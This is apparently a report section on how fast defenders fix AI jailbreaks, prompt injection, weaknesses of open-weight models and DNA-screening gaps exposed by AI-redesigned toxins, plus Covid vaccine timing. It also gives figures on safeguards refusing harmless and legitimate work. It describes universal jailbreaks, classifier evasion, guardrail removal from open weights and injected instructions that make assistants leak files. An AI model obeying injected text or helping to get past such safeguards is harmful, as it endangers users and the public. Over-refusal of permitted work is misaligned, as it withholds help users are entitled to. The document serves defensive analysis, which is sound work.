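GLM-5.3 also gave defenders outside Glasswing access to a model close to Mythos Preview. A hospital can now run it on its own machines without applying to Anthropic or sending the company any data. But Ee and Kraprayoon's point about weak defenders still applies, because the hospital also needs staff who can check the model's findings and change the hospital's systems without interrupting patient care.

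## Jailbreaks of hosted and downloadable models

When OpenAI or Anthropic changes a filter on its own servers, every later request passes through the new version. Deployment can take minutes because no neglected machines keep running the old version, as happens with PHP. Most of the delay in dealing with a jailbreak comes earlier, while the developer learns of it and prepares a fix that doesn't make the model worse for other users.

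The new filter covers only one company's models, though. A jailbreak can endanger anyone, whereas a flaw in a shop's server mainly endangers that shop, and an attacker who loses access to one model can try another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Even a quick fix to Claude or GPT would therefore do little to hinder an attacker willing to switch to Grok or Gemini.

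### From report to release

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, and privately sends the developer the whole conversation. The developer first tries to reproduce it. This is harder than with ordinary software because the same input may work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI's safety bug bounty accepts reports of some attacks on AI agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves staff time, but it excludes attacks that could still be dangerous. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

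Next, the developer collects or generates more examples of the attack and uses them to retrain the model or a *classifier*, a separate program that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless. In the meantime, the developer can suspend the accounts of people who use the jailbreak. After retraining, it reruns old jailbreaks in case any of them work again, and checks how many harmless requests the new version refuses.

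A filter's rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests matters because attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts. A filter that stops 95% of the attempts and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the other requests will block 950 attempts and about 100,000 harmless requests. More than 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless test requests, up from 1%. Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

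### Published response times

The best documented response times are for flaws that government testers reported. From May to August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK's AISI in roughly weekly rounds of testing and fixing, and AISI submitted more than a dozen reports. OpenAI says it fixed two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from CAISI in the US. Those flaws were in the software around the model, which engineers can correct without retraining anything, so a jailbreak probably can't be fixed in much less than a day.

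AISI also had unusual access, including to OpenAI's internal policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and OpenAI staff were waiting for its reports. A stranger's report may take much longer to reach the right person. OpenAI's target of three business days for responding to reports of security vulnerabilities covers only the first reply. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, developers often provide no clear route for reporting jailbreaks, and its contributors have had to approach people they already knew. They write that Anthropic keeps its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks closed but runs a more open one for cyber, and they attribute the difference more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk.

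No large developer appears to publish regular figures on how long it takes to fix reported jailbreaks, comparable to Verizon's figures for software patching. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a typical jailbreak stays open for a day or a month after someone reports it. In *From bugs to bypasses*, UK AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explored how to adapt software disclosure practices to AI safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks, and that it had a response team on duty around the clock. Common ratings would make published response times more useful, because a developer could otherwise get a good average by fixing many trivial jailbreaks quickly.

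### How much one example teaches

A fix is more useful if it also stops attacks similar to the reported one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a defence could generalise from very few examples. Because attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release, Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each type quickly, instead of trying to resist every attack in advance.

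Peng and colleagues used six known types of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o, each with a filter that checked incoming requests. The defender saw one or a few successful examples of each type. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each type, aimed at a range of other harmful requests. They compared five ways of using this material, testing on new attacks of the same six types and on variants the defender had not seen. Retraining the filter on the material worked best.

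After one example of each type, the retrained filter cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 240-fold and that of unfamiliar variants more than 15-fold. The variants therefore kept about 16 times as large a share of their original success rate, which gave an attacker good reason to change a jailbreak that had stopped working. Much of the reduction came from training on the imitations. Without them, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when the filter trained on all of them.

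Refusals of harmless requests barely rose, but this result may overstate how well the method works, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection.

The experiment began when the defender already had an example of a jailbreak, so it didn't measure how long a developer would take to notice a new one. It also didn't measure response times in hours or days. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew the method might design attacks around it, and thought it unsuitable as the only protection where a single harmful answer could cause great damage. The method works better when an attacker needs many exchanges with the model, because the developer then has time to step in.

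### Filters trained before an attack

Developers can also do much of this work before anyone reports an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic for doing so. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers that fit each category, and software then translates, rephrases and disguises them. Anthropic trains one classifier on this material to check requests and another to check the answer as the model writes it, which can stop the model partway through. To cover a new hazard, the developer edits the list and generates new examples.

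Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on nearly all forbidden requests in a subject. They spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from an ordinary software bug that let a little more text through after the prototype's classifier had flagged it.

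The prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic trained a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. In automated tests, a model with the new classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing often mentioned alongside these modest increases were done on the prototype.

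In February 2025 Anthropic also invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight forbidden questions. Within a week four people had got it to answer all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Thousands of hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak are therefore limited evidence that none exists.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the older design and developed three successors. The first, a combined filter, reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The second saves money by running a cheap check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The third, which they call production-grade, makes the first check even cheaper by reading the protected model's internal activity. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight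 forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Combined filter | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the large reduction in computing. Cunningham and colleagues advertise a 40-fold reduction relative to the combined filter, which used the most computing of the four, but the reduction is about 29-fold relative to the older design. They also compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% rate from 2025. In their own tests, however, the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one.

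The gain in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours and failed on at least one of the eight questions. If the system were no stronger than the older design, they would have found an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

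A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Two methods of evading the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the wide gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

### Expert hours needed to defeat safeguards

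AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but they are getting harder to find for some models. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

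Davies, head of AISI's red team (the group that simulates attacks), attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. More capable models are generally not much harder to jailbreak, since differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Protection also varies by type of request within a single model. On one model, a universal jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

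The newest figures are from 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's account by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

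After its release, GPT-5.6 Sol was nevertheless one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test. The fixes may have helped, and AISI's testers may have been harder to stop than FAR.AI's. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which the company says it has mitigated. It calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models".

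Criminals may need longer than six hours to break a new model, because AISI's testers are specialists and developers often give them information that outsiders lack. But once someone shares a universal jailbreak, others need almost no skill to use it, so the time to find one and the time to fix it both matter. Suppose outsiders need 30 days to find a new jailbreak after the developer closes the last one, and the developer takes 3 days to close each. A working jailbreak then exists 9% of the time. If the developer closes each one in a day, that falls to about 3%. If safeguards take ten times as long to break, it falls to 1%, even with three-day fixes. Attackers who keep a jailbreak secret can use it for longer than this calculation assumes.

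### Prompt injection

A jailbreak comes from the model's user, whereas in *prompt injection*, which the programmer Simon Willison named in September 2022, the user is usually the victim. Someone else places instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model that reads the text on the user's behalf follows them. For instance, an assistant asked to summarise a message might send the user's private files to the person who wrote it.

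Developers can train a model to ignore each attack they learn of, but the general weakness has lasted more than four years. A language model receives its user's instructions and the text it is supposed to work on in the same form, and nobody has found a reliable way to stop it from following instructions that appear in the text. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem with injected commands by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally firm separation.

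OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show that it resists attacks better than its predecessor but is still vulnerable. In the company's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, an 18-fold drop in failures. Gray Swan, a security company, used a separate set of 1,810 attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0%, only a threefold drop. An attacker who tried a dozen such scenarios could still expect about one success.

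The two tests count attempts differently, but that may not be the only reason for the gap. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses it in its own tests, so the training may help most against the kind of attack it covered, as Peng and colleagues found with jailbreaks.

Because some attacks will get through, developers also limit what a deceived model can do. OpenAI trains its agents to ask the user before making purchases or sending certain messages. This can prevent harm from an attack nobody has seen before, but only if the user reads the request before approving it. Every extra question also makes the agent less useful.

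### Weights that anyone can download

An open-weight model runs without any connection to its developer, so the developer can publish a safer version but can't change the copies people already have. Software makers have a similar problem when users don't install patches, but most of those users want to be protected, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to keep the less safe version.

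Someone running a downloadable model can leave out its filter, which is a separate program, and Davies notes that anyone who holds the weights can remove the guardrails. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. At that ratio, work that takes an expert seven hours on a closed model would take 28 minutes on an open-weight one. Making open-weight models much harder to compromise would still have limited value, because one person who succeeds can share the altered model with everyone else.

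Deleting the official download only makes the model less convenient to get, so the hazard lasts until the model is no longer useful to attackers. If a hazard has a 2% chance of causing harm each month it stays open, the total chance is about 0.5% if a developer closes it in a week and 70% if it stays open for five years.

Developers can therefore best reduce this risk before release. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less for anyone to unlock. It can test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous. It can also give defenders early access, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. All of these steps have drawbacks for legitimate users, and a developer must decide whether to take them without knowing what people will later learn to do with the model.

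Companies that run open-weight models for customers can add filters on their own servers after a model's release, as quickly as OpenAI or Anthropic can. These filters apply to people who don't have the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves, and probably stop much casual misuse. But a determined attacker can rent general-purpose computers and run the model without the filters.

The remaining option is adaptation, such as patching software the model could attack, training staff to recognise messages it could write, and checking orders for materials it could help someone misuse. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about half a year in cybersecurity, so even a hosted model that nobody could jailbreak would delay the need for these defences by only months.

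## Screening DNA orders against AI-designed proteins

A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. An attacker with an open-weight model still needs physical materials, usually including DNA, and a company that sells DNA can refuse the order whichever model the attacker used. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, points out on Microsoft Research's podcast that cybersecurity has no equally clear-cut checkpoint.

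### How suppliers check an order

A biologist who wants to study a protein sends the DNA sequence that encodes it to a synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Before making the DNA, the company uses software to compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flag close matches for review. The company also screens the customer, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, this means checking who is ordering, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

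Checks based on similarity had problems before AI. A DNA sequence determines the order of amino acids in a protein, and many different sequences can produce the same protein. Biologists began rewriting DNA so that other organisms would make a protein more efficiently, which left it looking much less like the original. Companies that had compared only DNA had to start comparing proteins too.

AI design tools change the protein itself. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Quite different chains can fold into similar shapes, so a tool that proposes new chains for a given shape might produce a protein that acts like a known toxin but whose amino acid sequence resembles nothing in the database. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

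### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin, only as computer files. They asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whether their screening would catch the variants. Almost all of the variants passed. They went through "like a hot knife through butter", according to Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software (The Tech, *Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025).

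Horvitz and Wittmann showed their internal report, dated 27 October 2023, to a few trusted people. Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised Horvitz not to distribute it. A White House science official called the discovery the first "zero-day" in AI and biosecurity. The vulnerability doesn't meet the definition used earlier for software flaws, because there is no record of anyone exploiting it.

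The group then followed the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure. Wittmann says all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. That first patch dealt with ricin, but software adjusted to catch one toxin might still miss others, so the group extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins) and generated more than 70,000 variants. In about July 2024, it told synthesis companies worldwide about the flaw and where to get the updated software. It did so through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members in 10 countries.

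| Event | Date | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | around the start of October 2023 | – |
| First patches, for ricin variants | October 2023 | 1–2 weeks |
| Suppliers told, with tested patches | about July 2024 | 9–10 months |
| Preprint | December 2024 | 14 months |
| Paper in *Science* | 2 October 2025 | 24 months |

According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the private work took ten months. The development lag was about two weeks for a partial fix and most of a year for one the group had tested widely enough to recommend. Consortium members could protect themselves long before the *Science* paper came out, but some of the hundreds of suppliers outside the consortium may have heard nothing until the preprint.

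Before the upgrade, results varied widely among the four tools tested. One flagged only about 23% of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and some detection rates for ricin were zero. Most software makers then released upgrades, which raised average detection to 72%. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports a higher final average of 97%.

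The 72% average covers all the variants, including many that would probably never work as toxins, while the 97% average covers only those more likely, according to computer predictions, to behave like the natural protein. If the predictions are reasonably accurate, most of the variants still missed are harmless, and a tool that flagged them all might also stop a lot of legitimate research.

The other 3% is a more serious concern. It is an average across tools, so a supplier with the weakest tool may miss more. But a flagged order also prompts the supplier to check the customer. Someone who tried to order ten such variants would almost certainly have at least one flagged, and a supplier that took the flag seriously could then refuse that person's other orders.

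### Access to the data

Deciding what to publish took far longer than patching the software. Wittmann puts it at a year and a half to nearly two years. Some experts told the group that nobody could build defences without the details, while others said the details should never be published. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz wasn't surprised, because the group had kept it vague to stop the wrong people from reproducing the work.

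As a compromise, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) eventually published their findings in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* but entrusted the riskiest material to IBBIS. The material is divided into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the computer code. Applicants need a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, and a reason for wanting the data. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply.

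Fewer people can check the work under this arrangement, but Alexanian thinks it allowed the group to publish more than it otherwise would have. The *Science* paper restored a lot of information missing from the preprint, and she says researchers found its argument more convincing than earlier warnings because the paper contained data.

### Computer predictions and laboratory tests

All the detection figures depend on computer predictions. The group predicted the shape of each variant and compared it with the natural protein, but a protein can have nearly the right shape and still not work. Making the variants would have meant producing thousands of possible poisons. Nobody made any, so the number that would be toxic is unknown.

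A later laboratory study avoided this problem by redesigning harmless proteins and testing whether the new versions still worked. The results are somewhat reassuring, according to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), because the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both keeps its function and differs enough from the original to get past the patched software. The results are weaker evidence about how dangerous the flaw was before the patch, or still is at a supplier that hasn't installed it.

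The 2026 paper also tested whether the patched tools could recognise the redesigned sequences from short pieces. Two of the four did so reliably without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better. The paper concludes that patched screening is effective against widely used design tools, but several of its authors work for companies that make or use the screening software, so independent tests would be valuable.

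It is uncertain how long the patch will keep working. It still relies on some resemblance to natural proteins, and Wittmann and colleagues expect it to become less effective as design tools improve. A tool that could design working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones would defeat it. Screening would then have to predict what a protein does, which *Beyond sequence similarity* argues is feasible, with toxins as the easiest place to start. Work on such systems has begun, but none is ready for use. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the consortium, would like the Paraphrase test repeated every six months, because the AI tools used in it were already two years old by October 2025.

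### From guidance to requirements

No government required suppliers to install the patch. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s for voluntary use by companies (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The guidance the US government issued in 2010 was also voluntary.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the first federal requirement, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, in April 2024. It required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened, but didn't regulate suppliers directly. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned dates as 26 April 2025 for the first stage and 13 October 2026 for a second stage with stricter checks.

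President Trump then withdrew the Biden order behind the framework, which left the framework's standing unclear. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to start, he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by 3 August 2025. In September 2026 the government agency ASPR was still promising, on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an update once the new version was available.

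The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 459 days late. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, describes it as a workable system with real penalties. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

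The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make their own DNA without going through a supplier's checks. Apart from limited offline use, new machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, about a year after the stricter stage of the old framework was due and four years after Horvitz and Wittmann found the flaw. Some of that time will go into writing standards and certifying suppliers, which a patch doesn't require. But suppliers have had usable screening software for about two decades, and for most of that time the countermeasure was incomplete because they weren't required to use it.

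*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays three American researchers' comments to *Science* on the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy, but finds some of its key terms vague and objects that it applies only to researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages makers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it, so old machines could remain a gap for years.

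About a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Extending screening requirements to this research would take a law, and Congress has two bipartisan bills. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027. NTI is asking the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the new session. It wants the law to cover every supplier and to authorise NIST to test software against AI-designed sequences.

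Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, blame the delay on congressional gridlock, changes of administration and budget cuts. Opposition from industry doesn't explain it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter that called for a law in June, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with others that save money by not screening. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that large firms find compliance easier than small ones, so a badly designed rule could entrench the large firms.

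Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would go further than the American policy by binding every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. The EU is expected to adopt it in 2027 at the earliest, and suppliers would then need time to comply. A New Zealand bill that would make screening compulsory has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.

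### Whether the lag has closed

The Paraphrase Project is perhaps the best example so far of defenders acting early on an AI hazard. Researchers trying to prevent harm found the flaw in DNA order screening, told the right people, and had a partial fix in place within two weeks. No one is known to have misused the flaw. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the important thing was that researchers had recognised the problem early.

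The speed of the response is better established than the amount of harm it avoided. The absence of known misuse is weak evidence that the patch prevented any, because very few people have both the desire and the skill to make a toxin this way. Two years without known misuse would be likely even without the patch. It is also unclear when the hazard became usable, or whether it ever did, because nobody has shown that a redesigned toxin would have worked.

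A more serious objection is that the patch works only on orders that someone screens. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) itself describes most screening as voluntary and unevenly applied. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of suppliers that screen is probably higher than one in ten, because a company can screen without advertising it. The share of orders screened is higher still, since the largest suppliers commonly screen. BGI, a big Chinese supplier, belongs to the consortium, for example, even though China has no national screening rules.

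A hypothetical example shows how much the share of suppliers that screen matters. Suppose someone orders DNA for a redesigned toxin from a supplier chosen at random. If a tenth of suppliers screen, and their software catches a quarter of such orders, the chance of catching this one is 2.5%. Upgrading the software to catch 97% would raise the chance to 9.7%. Keeping the old software but persuading 80% of suppliers to screen would raise it to 20%, and doing both would raise it to about 78%. The upgrade helps much more when most suppliers screen. When most don't, redesigning the toxin makes little difference, because suppliers that don't screen wouldn't catch the natural toxin either.

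IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that roughly 80% of suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that full coverage isn't necessary as long as a would-be attacker can't tell which suppliers screen. That uncertainty may be hard to preserve, though, because federally funded buyers need to know which suppliers are certified. Sentinel Bio, which works on biological security, has adopted more than 80% as a target for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026).

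Suppliers that have a screening system may also fail to use it well. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered parts of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. Better software for spotting redesigned proteins wouldn't have made those companies check the customer more carefully. For this reason, Joshua and colleagues also want 90% of suppliers to pass realistic tests.

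The lag is therefore short for large suppliers that installed the patch, but it has not ended for everyone else. US rules may affect foreign suppliers too. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30–40% of purchases worldwide, and that a rule for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell there. The current policy has less influence because it covers only federally funded buyers.

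Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, partly because people can modify a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Those measures would also help in a natural pandemic, which screening could not prevent.

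## Covid-19 vaccines and the 100-day target

In a natural pandemic, the most important countermeasure is usually a vaccine, and Covid-19 is a rare case in which researchers have estimated how many lives a shorter lag would have saved. An epidemic differs from most software attacks because each infected person can infect others. If cases double every five weeks, a five-week delay adds as many cases as the epidemic has produced since it began.

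The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days. For Covid-19, that would have meant April 2020, but the first vaccines arrived in December. CEPI's *What will it take?* compares recorded cases at those two points and finds that they rose from just over 2 million in April to almost 70 million by December. The true growth was probably smaller, because few people could get a test in April.

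### From the genome to the first doses

Scientists released the genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020. Three days later the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine. The rest of the work took until December:

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 January 2020 | 13 January | 3 |
| First batch and laboratory tests | 13 January | 16 March | 63 |
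| Early trials | 16 March | 27 July | 133 |
| Large efficacy trial and US authorisation | 27 July | 18 December | 144 |

Design took less than 1% of the 343 days, and the trials took about 80%. Years of earlier work on two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, made the quick design possible. Manufacturing doesn't appear as a separate stage because companies began making doses during the trials, at the risk of having to throw them away.

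A vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech was slightly faster. Britain authorised it on 2 December. According to *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), the first person outside a trial received a Covid-19 vaccine on 8 December. That was 333 days after the release of the genome.

Many countries then waited longer for doses than the world had waited for a vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted every country to vaccinate 40% of its people by the end of 2021, 388 days after the first dose. More than 90 countries missed that target, and over 40 of them did not reach 20%. Factories had not made enough vaccine for everyone, and richer countries received a disproportionate share of the doses.

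Vaccines saved an estimated 19.8 million lives in their first year, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*. Meeting the WHO target would have saved about 600,000 more.

### Lives lost in 232 days

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many people would have died if vaccination had started on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it did. They used a standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, and added vaccination, boosters and fading immunity. For each of 180 countries and territories, they estimated how fast the virus must have spread to produce the recorded excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. Using excess deaths avoids relying on official Covid-19 counts, which missed many deaths. They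 then reran each epidemic with the earlier vaccination date and compared deaths up to the end of 2021.

The earlier vaccine would have prevented 8.33 million deaths, or 57% of the total. That averages about 36,000 lives for each day saved, though the benefit of each day would have varied enormously with the state of the epidemic. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the prevented deaths, because a severe wave of the delta variant reached many of them in 2021 before vaccines did. High-income countries, most of which had vaccinated widely before they lifted restrictions, account for only 1.33 million.

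Barnsley and colleagues also modelled better distribution. In one scenario, factories never run short of doses, and in another, every country vaccinates 40% of its people in the first year and gives boosters to 40% in the second year. Combining both with the earlier start raises deaths prevented to 11.01 million.

These figures assume that governments would have kept restrictions such as school closures for just as long as they really did. With a vaccine available in April, many would surely have lifted them sooner. The study therefore includes two alternatives, in which governments lift restrictions once enough people have had the vaccine:

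| Restrictions | Deaths prevented by earlier vaccine (millions) | With more manufacturing and fairer distribution (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| As in reality | 8.33 | 11.01 |
| Lifted early over about six months, schools first | 7.12 | 10.30 |
| Lifted early over two months | 5.76 | 9.20 |

Better manufacturing and distribution matter more when governments relax restrictions early. They add about a third to the lives saved if restrictions stay as they were, but about 60% if governments lift them over two months. A country that reopens because its oldest people are vaccinated leaves everyone else exposed until more doses arrive. In return, the average country spends 70 fewer days under restrictions with the earlier vaccine alone, and 133 fewer with better distribution too.

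The range across these scenarios reflects the uncertainty better than the study's margin for its main estimate (7.70 to 8.68 million), which does not account for different government decisions. Other assumptions could also change the estimate. Earlier vaccination might have slowed the evolution of new variants or brought forward variants that evade immunity, such as omicron. People who knew a vaccine was coming might have followed restrictions more or less carefully.

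The most generous assumption is probably that countries would have received doses at the same pace as they did, but 232 days earlier. By December 2020, manufacturers had spent months expanding production. To supply doses at the same pace from April, they would have needed the factories and supplies in place before the virus was discovered. The estimate therefore includes the benefits of both faster testing and faster manufacture, and quicker trials alone would have saved fewer lives.

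CEPI paid for the study, although Barnsley and colleagues say they were free to design it as they wished. The results are also less optimistic than CEPI's claim that a vaccine in 100 days would give the world a fighting chance to "extinguish" a future pandemic threat. In the main scenario, more than 6 million people still die by the end of 2021. However, Barnsley and colleagues did not model a campaign that concentrates the first doses around early outbreaks, which might do better.

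### Preparing before the virus appears

CEPI proposed the 100 Days Mission in 2021, and the G7 and G20 have endorsed it. The Mission aims to have a vaccine authorised for emergency use and ready for mass production within 100 days after a pandemic threat is recognised. It sets similar targets for tests and treatments. Barnsley and colleagues modelled a vaccine already in use by day 100, but a vaccine that is only ready for mass production by then would reach people later.

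*Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (Saville, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) argues that existing best practices could shorten vaccine development, but that shortening it much further requires substantial changes to the process. Most of those changes involve doing work before an outbreak.

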